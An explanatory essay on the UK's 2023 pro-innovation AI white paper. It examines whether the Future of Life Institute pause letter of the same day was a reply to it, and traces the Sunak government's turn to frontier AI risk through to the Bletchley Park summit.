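# The UK's 2023 "pro-innovation" AI white paper, the pause letter and the turn to frontier risk

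## Were the white paper and the pause letter published on the same day, and was one a reply to the other?

On 29 March 2023 the British government published its plan for regulating artificial intelligence (AI), which left the work to existing regulators. Early the same morning, London time, a US non-profit had released an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Reporters immediately covered the two together. Within weeks the government of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was talking about extreme risks from advanced AI, and in November it hosted an international summit on them at Bletchley Park. A brief account can make the letter look like an answer to a complacent white paper, and the government's later shift look like a U-turn. Whether the letter was an answer depends on the dates and on whom each document addressed, and both are easy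 to get wrong.

### The two documents

A white paper presents a British government's planned policy to Parliament, usually before there is a bill and often with an invitation to comment. It has no legal force. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), Michelle Donelan, Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI in their own fields, with no new regulator and, at first, no new legislation. A consultation ran until 21 June.

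The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is far shorter. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The Institute's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, as Kahn (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The Institute says its mission is to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, and it campaigned on autonomous weapons as well as AI. Most headlines led with Elon Musk, a signatory whom the BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* identified as an external adviser to the Institute. His foundation also gave it money, though how much is less clear. DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause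 on AI development* (2023) described Musk as the main funder, citing the EU's transparency register, while Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, corrected "primary" donor to "major". Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

GPT-4, the point of comparison in that demand, was OpenAI's newest large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text so that it can summarise, answer or continue text it is given). OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. It could hold a conversation, compose songs, summarise long documents and answer questions about objects in a picture. No company had released a more capable model at the time.

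### When did the letter come out?

The Institute's web page gives the letter's publication date as 22 March 2023, and Reuters described the letter as "dated March 22". The public did not see it that day because the Institute had put it under a press embargo, which let journalists read the text early but not report on it until an agreed time. 22 March is probably the day staff finished the text or began collecting names, though the page does not explain the date.

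The embargo on the letter seems to have ended at midnight in New York, or 05:00 in London, on Wednesday 29 March. Perrigo's (2023) article for TIME, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, has a timestamp of 04:01 UTC, one minute after that. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted a link to the letter, under the title *FLI open letter*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who work on AI risk. A mirror of the forum gives the time of the post as 04:04, without a time zone. If that is UTC, the post followed the TIME article by three minutes, which fits a midnight embargo. If it is London time, the post went up about an hour before the article, which is possible but fits less well. Either way, the date in London was 29 March. DW's reporters also gave that date for the letter, as did a member of the House of Lords whose question about it appears in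 Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Some people saw the letter shortly before its launch. In an FAQ published two days later, the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media and that others had maliciously added false names before the launch. Perrigo reported that the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefly appeared among the signatories, although the letter called for a halt to his own company's work. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found both Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list before the embargo lifted. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened their vetting. After the launch, Altman's name reappeared and the rapper Ja Rule's was added. With just over 1,100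 names displayed, the Institute stopped showing new ones until it could catch up.

That pause probably explains why two signature counts from 31 March differ so widely. Reuters counted more than 1,800, while the Institute's *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) claimed over 30,000. The smaller figure appears to include only displayed names, and the larger one everyone who had filled in the form.

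The letter's printed date has caused mistakes. Writers who count from GPT-4's release to 22 March get eight days, and so say that the letter came out a week after the model. The true interval was fifteen days, so Perrigo's "just two weeks after" was right. Tech Newsday's *Experts calls for a pause in AI development* (2023), a report of 3 April that follows the Reuters story closely, says the letter was "issued" on 22 March, where Reuters had said "dated". This error matters for the British side of the story because it puts the letter a week before the white paper, so that Donelan appears to have had seven days to consider a public warning and to have gone ahead regardless.

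The letter probably went live at about five in the morning in London and the full white paper later that day, which left hours at most for a reply. The government's publication page, *AI regulation* (2023), dates the white paper to 29 March but gives no time. *UK government outlines AI regulation*, a report in the trade magazine Research Live based on a press release, said the full paper would follow "later today". Politico's *UK goes light-touch on AI* (2023) also reported that the letter went live first. The press release came out before the white paper and may have come out before the letter too, but its exact hour is uncertain.

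### Who was each document answering?

The white paper could not have been written in reply to the pause letter, which became public only on the morning the white paper was published. The white paper is a long document, and it came with an impact assessment and a set of consultation questions. No evidence suggests that officials saw an embargoed copy of the letter in the week before, and even that would not explain the white paper, since its main parts date from earlier.

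The framework came from a policy paper of 18 July 2022, in which the government proposed a set of principles for existing regulators to apply. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded, according to PwC's *Government sets out approach to regulating AI*. In 2022 ministers had wanted only a small layer of coordination between regulators, but many respondents asked for more, so the white paper gave central government a list of functions, including monitoring risks across the economy and scanning for new ones. Some readers were disappointed that little else had changed. John Buyers, head of AI at the law firm Osborne Clarke, told Tech Monitor that the white paper added little to what the government had revealed the previous summer.

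The other source was Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who had led a review of how regulation could help new digital technologies. He concluded that Britain had only a short time to create the conditions for companies building the most general AI models. He also recommended a "sandbox", a trial scheme in which firms test products while several regulators supervise them together. Computer Weekly reported that the government accepted his recommendations in full in mid-March, before the letter was public. Donelan adopted the sandbox in the white paper, with £2 million to fund it.

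In her statement to the House of Commons that day, *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, Donelan (2023) credited both the 2022 proposals and Vallance's report. She did not mention the letter, and neither did her department's press release, the UK government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation in first artificial intelligence white paper*. She placed her plan between "more rigid approaches" to regulation and the view that government need not intervene at all. The first clearly meant the European Union, whose lawmakers were then working on a detailed AI Act. Her comparison left out people who wanted to halt the training of large models, which is unsurprising if she wrote it before they had made the news.

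Neither document was a reply to the other. The letter's signatories addressed AI labs and never mentioned Britain. News reports at the time, such as GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out of control artificial intelligence race* (2023), treated the letter as a response to the release of GPT-4. The only document it explicitly answers is a statement by OpenAI. The company had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computation they used. The signatories quoted this, agreed with it, and wrote that "that point is now."

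The Institute may have known of the July 2022 proposals and disliked them, but if so, it did not say so even after the white paper appeared. Akhil's newsletter of 31 March mostly promoted the letter. It mentioned the British plan in a single line in a list of policy updates, next to items about talks on autonomous weapons: "The United Kingdom published its AI White Paper." If the Institute had meant the letter as a public attack on the white paper, it would surely have told the newsletter's 25,000 subscribers.

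### How the coverage joined them

The link between the white paper and the letter came from commentators, some of whom drew it more strongly than others. The law firm Slaughter and May's briefing, *UK's plans for AI Regulation published on day Elon Musk calls for pause* (2023), opened with the shared date and then summarised the white paper on its own terms. Politico built its article on the contrast between Musk urging humanity to get a grip on AI and ministers in London praising its benefits. Tech Monitor's reporter went further and wrote that the government's approach "runs counter" to the arguments in the letter.

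The trade press linked the two more bluntly. The day after publication, Decision Marketing ran the headline *UK sits back despite fears of 'dangerous' AI arms race*, though in the article it claimed only that the paper "coincides with" the letter. In Scotland, Turner's Digit article, headlined *UK Gov Launches First AI White Paper Amid Open Letter Pushback*, came closest to presenting the letter as a reaction to the paper. "Pushback" is the wrong word, since the signatories were pushing against OpenAI and its rivals.

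The BBC mostly covered the two separately. Its report on the white paper, *UK rules out new AI regulator*, does not mention the letter. Its report on the letter ends by noting that the signatories wanted new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, and that Britain had ruled out a new AI regulator. This compares the two positions fairly without claiming that either side was addressing the other.

### What ministers said about the letter

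Once both documents were out, ministers had to respond to the letter. Paul Scully, a junior minister in Donelan's department, spoke to the BBC. Politico reported that he was unsure about pausing AI development and thought the government's proposals ought to settle the worries of Musk and the others. The exact wording should be treated with some caution, because neither of the BBC's two web articles includes these remarks and the Politico piece is available in a copy on a blog. If the account is right, Scully was offering the white paper as an answer to the letter, although his colleagues had written it for another purpose.

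A fuller reply came on 17 April, when Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a written question from 30 March about whether the department would respond to the letter. He first distanced himself from the letter, writing that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were real and that some of the researchers it cited had raised concerns. Both statements were accurate but did little to support the government's case. By then the Institute had acknowledged the false names and said that every signatory at the top of the list was genuine.

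Reuters found four researchers who objected to the letter. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, accused its backers of ignoring "active harms right now", and her co-authors Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised it on Twitter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, pointed out that AI could worsen existential risks, such as nuclear war, without reaching human-level intelligence. Their complaints that the Institute had picked the wrong dangers did not support the government's preference for waiting before legislating.

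Scully also wrote that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". This is true of the address at the top, but he left out the signatories' request that governments step in if the labs refused to pause, and he did not say whether Britain would. In the rest of the answer he claimed common ground, writing that the central risk function promised in the white paper was "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter" and that the government's work on technical standards was in keeping with efforts to develop shared safety protocols. He also pointed to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers had announced before the letter came out.

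In the Lords, the government faced a more ambitious question about what plans it had to work with partners on the United Nations Security Council towards a six-month pause. The Foreign Office answered, also on 17 April, and likewise said that the letter was not expressly aimed at any government. It agreed that international collaboration was fundamental to dealing with AI risk and cited the white paper as evidence of that view, but offered no plan for the Security Council. The two answers are worded so similarly that the departments were almost certainly working from one agreed line.

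## What did the white paper propose, and how far was it from what the letter asked?

Scully was partly right to claim common ground with the pause letter. The white paper included a plan to monitor extreme risks and a suggestion for tracking the largest models, though short summaries tend to leave both out. But it would not have required any company to stop training a model, or even to tell the government that it had started.

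### The scheme, step by step

Britain had no single law on AI in 2023. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, described a fragmented network of rules. Some applied to everyone, such as data protection and equality law, while others applied only to particular products, such as medical devices. Ministers wanted to keep this network and coordinate it better.

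The UK government did not give AI a strict legal definition, which it thought would date quickly. Instead, it defined AI by two features that make it hard to regulate. The first is adaptivity. An AI system finds patterns in its training data, often ones that people cannot easily see, and may learn to do things its programmers never planned, which makes its results hard to explain. The second is autonomy. Some systems make decisions without a person's continuing control, so it can be hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Large language models have both features, so the white paper covered them.

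Regulators would look at what people used AI for, rather than at the technology itself. The government refused to assign a single risk level to a whole sector or technology. It reasoned that even in critical infrastructure, a system that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger. A chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop needs less scrutiny than similar software used in medical diagnosis. The government also wanted regulators to consider what would be lost by not using AI, for example in healthcare.

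To guide them, it set out five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions as far as the risk requires
- AI should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights
- it should be clear who is accountable for each system
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and seek redress.

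The principles were non-statutory, so no law would oblige regulators to apply them, and they brought no new powers. The white paper warned in a footnote that a regulator could face a legal challenge if it tried to enforce a principle beyond its existing remit. It also said the scheme would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage, so the fifth principle, contestability and redress, depended on existing routes.

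The white paper illustrates its approach with a fictional recruitment company that uses AI to shortlist job applicants. The software may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired in the past. The regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies would be "supported and encouraged" to write joint guidance for such companies. The guidance could cover what to disclose, how to look for bias and how to let applicants contest a decision.

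Some regulators had told the government that they lacked the legal basis even to consider the principles, so ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to them "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers said they would not introduce the duty if the voluntary version worked well enough.

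The government kept the jobs that no single regulator could do. These central functions included keeping an economy-wide register of AI risks, checking whether the scheme worked and helping regulators interpret the principles consistently. A more independent body might take them over later, but the government would not create a new AI regulator, because ministers thought it would cause confusion and clash with existing regulators. Regulators would receive the principles within six months, but a first version of all the central functions and a draft of the risk register were not due until at least a year after publication.

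### What the government wrote about advanced AI

The white paper mentions threats to human survival only in a box about the central risk function, well after Donelan's foreword and the executive summary. There the UK government said it would monitor dangers that were unlikely but would do great damage, and gave two examples: AI's effect on biosecurity, and "existential risks" from artificial general intelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at almost any task. The government did not explain why it thought the probability was low. In the same box, it said that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating some risk, and it left any thresholds for stepping in to a later consultation.

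The white paper gave more space to foundation models. It admitted that researchers had not agreed on how these models work, what risks they pose or even how much they can do. In a case study on large language models, it also conceded the main weakness of its plan. Because such models have so many uses, they are "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", and a defect in one could quickly affect every product that other companies have built on it. Even so, the white paper judged it "premature" to take specific regulatory action, which it said could stifle innovation. The government would instead make language models a core focus of its monitoring.

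The same case study contains the idea closest to what the letter asked for. Officials suggested monitoring the compute that developers use to train a model, which is easier to measure than the data or skilled staff behind it. They added that the law might one day require developers to report their largest models. They proposed no threshold, and noted that compute might be a weaker guide to who has access to powerful models if development became more open-source. In the consultation, they asked whether people agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool.

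The government was more protective of developers on liability. It wrote in paragraph 81 that giving too much responsibility to the companies that build foundation models, on the grounds that others could use them in many ways, "would hamper innovation". It also worried that businesses would avoid AI if they were liable for systems they had only bought, and concluded that it was too soon to change anything. Some respondents to the 2022 proposals had argued nearly the opposite of paragraph 81. They thought rules aimed at foundation models, whose developers are often large companies, would help innovation by taking liability off smaller firms.

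The evidence suggests that officials did not add these passages later, when ministers were talking a lot about extreme risk. The correction slip, dated 4 July 2023, changed only the wording of some consultation questions. For example, officials replaced "adequately ensure" with "improve" in a question about the effect of disclosing AI use on transparency. The UK government called the mistakes minor, and by then the consultation had closed. The sentence on existential risk also appears in early reactions to the white paper, including one from a signatory of the pause letter.

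### The letter's demands beside the proposals

The signatories wanted labs to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute stressed in the letter that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. Its later *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) added that the pause would affect very few developers and leave products already on the market alone. Because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", the Institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of compute, but it did not give a figure.

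The signatories also listed what they thought governments and developers should build in the longer term. The table compares the main demands with the white paper's proposals.

| What the signatories asked for | What the government proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing about a pause | Absent |
| A government moratorium if the labs would not pause | No specific regulation of foundation models for now, because it would be premature | Refused |
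| New regulatory authorities dedicated to AI | Existing regulators, with central support | Refused |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute | Possible monitoring of training compute, perhaps with compulsory reporting | Floated |
| Auditing and certification | Support for voluntary audits and technical standards | Partly met |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | No change until the government had taken expert advice | Deferred |
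| Watermarking and other ways to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models | Nothing on watermarking; a question about making organisations disclose their use of AI | Absent |
| Public funding for technical safety research | A remark that alignment research is important, with no new money | Absent |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | None | Absent |

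Some of these verdicts need qualifying. Officials finished the white paper before the letter was public, so they cannot have rejected its call for a pause. The verdict that they refused a moratorium is inferred from their general position on foundation models. "Partly met" is generous for auditing, since there was not yet much auditing to support. BCS, the professional body for information technology, pointed out that no independently accredited certification schemes for AI existed yet, and that the international standards they would depend on were at least a year away.

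The government and the letter's signatories disagreed most over the burden of proof. The government based its five principles on the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the signatories cited the same OECD principles as a precedent for demanding proof of safety. The signatories wanted a lab to build a more powerful system only once it had good reason to think the risks manageable. The government would let the lab go ahead unless monitoring turned up a risk that existing law did not cover.

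The white paper and the letter did overlap, though. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who signed the letter, responded to the white paper in comments published by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He thought rules for each sector made sense for most AI applications, was pleased that the government was considering compute monitoring, and was encouraged that its risk function would cover existential risks. These were the parts of the white paper closest to what he had signed, although he also looked forward to advising the government, which gave him a reason to be polite. His colleague Shahar Avin, another signatory, had helped write research that the government cited. Officials also referred readers to an overview of alignment by the AI company Conjecture, whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, signed the letter.

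### A training run and a medical chatbot

Under the white paper, a London laboratory that began training a model larger than GPT-4 in April 2023 would not have had to tell any regulator, because no regulator had the power to require it.

Existing law would still have applied to parts of the project. If the training data included personal information, the laboratory would have had to follow data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces. Equality law would have applied if someone later used the model in a way that discriminated, and financial rules if a bank adopted it. None of these laws covers how capable a model is. The proposed duty to have due regard would not have helped, because it would bind only regulators. The central risk function, once it existed, might have noticed the project and suggested giving some regulator a wider remit. Only compulsory compute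 reporting would have changed the answer, and that was still a consultation question.

The gap remained in July. In a briefing that accompanied its report, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed requiring leading labs to notify the government when they began large training runs, so that officials would have early warning of new capabilities. It observed that many British regulators were in practice equipped to examine a technology only when it was used or sold.

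Now suppose another company builds a chatbot on the laboratory's model and sells it to clinics to recommend treatments. The scheme works much better here. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is responsible for it. The MHRA had published a plan for AI in medical devices in 2022 and was preparing guidance on how transparent such software must be. BCS noted that medical devices already have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets its legal requirements. Roberts and Floridi (2023), in *AI regulation in the UK*, saw medical devices as a good argument for the sector-based approach, because it would be inefficient for one body to regulate the device and another the AI inside it.

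But the chatbot is covered mainly because Parliament had already passed laws on medical devices, and the five principles add little to those. People are less protected where existing law covers less. The UK government itself gave the example of legal services, where regulation covers only six specific activities, so an AI system could write people's wills without any regulator overseeing it. Even in the medical case, the MHRA can deal with the company that sells the chatbot but may struggle to reach the laboratory, which is the one that can fix a fault in the underlying model.

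### Critics and defenders in 2023

Most critics in Britain wanted the government to put legal force behind its own principles, rather than a pause. Roberts and Floridi, writing six days after publication, saw no good reason to delay giving regulators the powers they needed. Ellen Judson (2023) welcomed the principles in *Principles alone won’t be enough to protect citizens’ human rights*, written for the think tank Demos, but predicted that without "the teeth of legal obligations" they would produce a patchwork of guidance and do little to change incentives. Her prediction was awkward for ministers, who had presented the scheme as a cure for a "complex patchwork" of existing rules. A consultation response from the University of Bristol, *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper*, also disputed that the new framework would be clearer.

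The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that even the proposed duty would achieve much, because a regulator could satisfy it by stating that it had considered the principles. The Institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament and to receive more money, noting that yearly spending on regulation in fields such as aviation and medicines runs to tens of millions of pounds or more. In answer to paragraph 81, it argued that British companies mostly adapt and install models that others have built, so if the law lets developers pass the risk down to their customers, much of it will fall on British firms. Ministers who wanted to protect innovation in Britain should have taken this seriously, but the white paper did not address it.

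In May, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) gave a balanced assessment in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*. They thought the sector-based approach had real strengths because regulators know their fields and can update guidance without waiting for a new law, whereas the EU was already having to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models. But they questioned whether British regulators would have the staff and independence to do the job. Government salaries could not compete with industry's, and ministers were also proposing a data protection bill that would require government approval for the Information Commissioner's codes of practice. They worried most about general-purpose AI. If several regulators read the same principles differently, companies could look for the most lenient one, and even a well-funded central team would find it hard to coordinate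 them all. They concluded that a sector-based approach was unlikely to be enough for such systems.

Defenders replied that the risks of a language model still depend on what people do with it. One witness told a UK Parliament committee that using a model to write poetry is different from using it to recommend medical treatment, and that existing regulators might be best placed to write any new rules. This argument is persuasive for most of the harms people were then reporting, but it does not address dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use, such as a lab losing control of a model or a thief stealing it.

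BCS defended the government's approach by arguing that a pause would be "asymmetric", because law-abiding companies might stop while criminals and rival states carried on and gained an advantage. It weakened its case by describing the letter as a call to pause all AI research, including work on climate change and disease. The signatories had expressly ruled out such a broad pause. BCS also thought it misleading to suggest that AI could become "too powerful" within even six years, a judgement that now looks mistaken. But its point about asymmetry does not depend on either mistake. The Future of Life Institute had replied to a version of that point in its FAQ, arguing that six months was too short for others to catch up and that the leading labs might welcome a pause if all of them committed to it. BCS thought such a commitment unrealistic, and the signatories, who wanted the pause to be verifiable,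 did not explain how anyone would verify it.

The objection is much weaker against the letter's other demands. A lab that must report a large training run can still carry on with it, so an honest company would lose little by complying even if a dishonest one didn't. BCS itself wanted AI companies to open their systems to independent audit.

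## Why did the Sunak government turn to frontier risk within weeks?

In April 2023 ministers still talked about large AI models mainly as something Britain should build and use. A month later the prime minister discussed existential threats with the heads of three AI companies, and by June he had announced an international summit on AI safety. The white paper remained government policy throughout.

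### April to September 2023

Ministers had announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March, in an update to Britain's defence and foreign policy review, and on 24 April they gave it an initial £100 million. They promised "sovereign" national capabilities in foundation models, for use in public services, in a press release that day titled *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and procurement, and its first pilots would start within six months. Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her main argument for safety was that people and businesses would not adopt AI they didn't trust.

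The mood changed in May. Early that month Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. In mid-May, according to a timeline in Verdict, Altman asked the US Congress for regulation to stop AI causing "significant harm to the world". A few days later Sunak and the other G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, called for "guardrails".

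On 24 May, eight weeks after the white paper, Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Officials had already mentioned existential risk in a box in the white paper, but now the prime minister had put his name to the idea alongside the people building the technology. In the same statement, he defended the white paper as a deliberately "agile response".

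Two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that it began as a polite conversation about economic opportunities. They said Sunak then surprised his guests by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November and persuaded them to let British officials test their models before release.

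The dates in this account do not quite fit, because the declaration came out six days after the meeting. Its organisers must have collected signatures beforehand, so Sunak may have heard about it early. Or the sources may have combined two conversations into one, which would also make it somewhat less certain that he had already planned the summit by 24 May.

Meanwhile the government had begun to object to the term "light-touch", which it had once encouraged. In May the minister for AI wrote to The Economist to dispute that the term described the British approach. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a firm that invests in AI companies, thought this surreal, because the magazine had borrowed the term from the government. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), supports that complaint. It describes ministers in 2022 asking regulators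 to act with a light touch and to prefer guidance to new burdens.

People in the industry were also concerned that the white paper was already becoming outdated, according to a summary of press coverage by the law firm Ropes & Gray. A few days before that summary, in late May, the Guardian had reported that Sunak was urging allies to negotiate an international agreement on AI, which might lead to a global regulator. MPs from several parties wanted a separate AI bill, possibly with a new regulator.

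On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the declaration that TIME's sources remembered. It was a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and executives signed it, including Hinton and all three of Sunak's visitors. Unlike the pause letter, it contained no specific request. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, suspected that one sentence was perhaps all that so many people could agree on.

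Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI could endanger humanity. It also cited the G7 talks and the Downing Street meeting, but did not mention the pause letter. The Foreign Secretary would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July. A peer had asked about a push for a pause, but this was to be only a briefing.

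In a speech in London on 12 June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about its risks. He announced that the three labs would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, although TIME later reported that his staff were still working out what that meant. The next day, in *Is the government’s approach to AI hardening?*, Hayward (2023) compared the speech with the April press release and noticed that Sunak now described the Taskforce's £100 million as money for "cutting-edge safety research". Hayward concluded that only the rhetoric had changed, since ministers had proposed no new regulation.

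On 18 June the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the Taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research before the summit a key focus and listed building British capability lower down. Hogarth agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. On 7 September ministers renamed his team the Frontier AI Taskforce. They explained later that month, in a statement recorded in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems. The team was still also responsible for finding uses for those systems in public services.

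### The October warning

A week before the summit, the government published three papers on the risks of frontier AI, dated 25 October and outlined in its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. In the first, a discussion paper, officials described what the most advanced models could do and how they might cause harm, through damage to society, misuse or loss of human control. The second drew on intelligence assessments and covered threats to safety and security up to 2025. In the third, the Government Office for Science set out possible futures to 2030. Gill (2023) pointed out in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* that officials also wrote in the discussion paper that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust that would deny people AI's benefits. Donelan had made a similar argument in April.

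Sunak gave his own view at the Royal Society the next day (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. He read out the extinction statement, then told people not to lose sleep over the risk, adding that some experts thought it would never happen.

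He also refused to legislate yet. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, arguing that Britain should presume in favour of innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Only the developers were then testing their models for safety, and he did not want them "marking their own homework", so he announced that the government would set up AISI to do its own tests. The pause letter had also cited how poorly people understood these models, but as a reason for the labs to wait.

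In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's premise that people do not understand AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. He was right about discrimination and privacy, where regulators already had plenty of evidence to work with. Sunak's point was stronger for the next generation of frontier models, since even their developers could not reliably predict their capabilities.

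### What the Bletchley summit produced

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day the governments agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Some accounts give 28 signatories and others 29, because the list includes the European Union, which is not a country. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), gives "28 countries" plus the EU. Ritchie and colleagues count 27 countries attending, probably leaving out the host. New Zealand joined in October 2024, so a count today would be higher.

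China and the United States both endorsed the text, and Sunak considered this an answer to people who had told him not to invite China. He also got most of the language he wanted. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) had reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he was pressing for the phrase "catastrophic harm". The governments agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

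The signatories made modest commitments. They resolved to identify the risks that concerned them all, build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and develop national policies, which could differ. They also promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. The Declaration is not legally binding, and it has no deadlines for national policies and no means of enforcement. One passage closely resembles the white paper, asking countries to consider "a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach".

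On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing, made up of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's xAI. China was not part of it. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. The agreement's text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is worded more cautiously. Governments would "plan" to invest in testing and share results where they safely could, and the participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) added that the companies would support independent testing of their next models. The companies did not promise to hold back models that did badly, and governments gained no power to make them do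 so.

Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, judged the progress limited but meaningful, and thought the labs' promise of early access came with few details. The summit also led to further summits in South Korea and France, and to a report on the state of AI science chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had signed the pause letter.

According to the Chair's Summary, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal basis "in due course". Another suggestion was that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which is very close to the burden of proof in the pause letter. Officials recorded this idea as a topic for future summits.

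### Did the pause letter cause the turn?

The pause letter came out in March, and by June the government was publicly worried about some of the same dangers. The evidence that the letter caused this change is mostly the timing.

When ministers explained themselves in the June press release and the October speech, they referred both times to the extinction statement and never to the pause letter. The letter may still have had some influence, because a government that had declined to back a pause would probably not have wanted to credit the people demanding one. But Scully's unenthusiastic answer in April gives little sign that the letter had changed minds in his department.

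The extinction statement has better support. Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in June, in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) also describes the June announcement as coming amid the alarm that followed the statement. But Sunak had discussed existential threats with the labs six days before the statement came out, so unless he had seen it in advance, it could explain why he continued to pursue the issue but not why he first took it up.

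Hinton's departure from Google fits the dates better, since it came three weeks before the Downing Street meeting. He had not signed the pause letter, so he was not just repeating its warning. Sunak probably had Hinton in mind when he spoke of AI's pioneers in June, but no direct evidence shows that Hinton changed Sunak's view.

Sunak gave the labs' warnings as a reason. In October he said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks. This shows that he found the warnings persuasive, but not that the labs had lobbied him into acting. If TIME's sources are right, he raised the subject himself in May, which surprised the chief executives.

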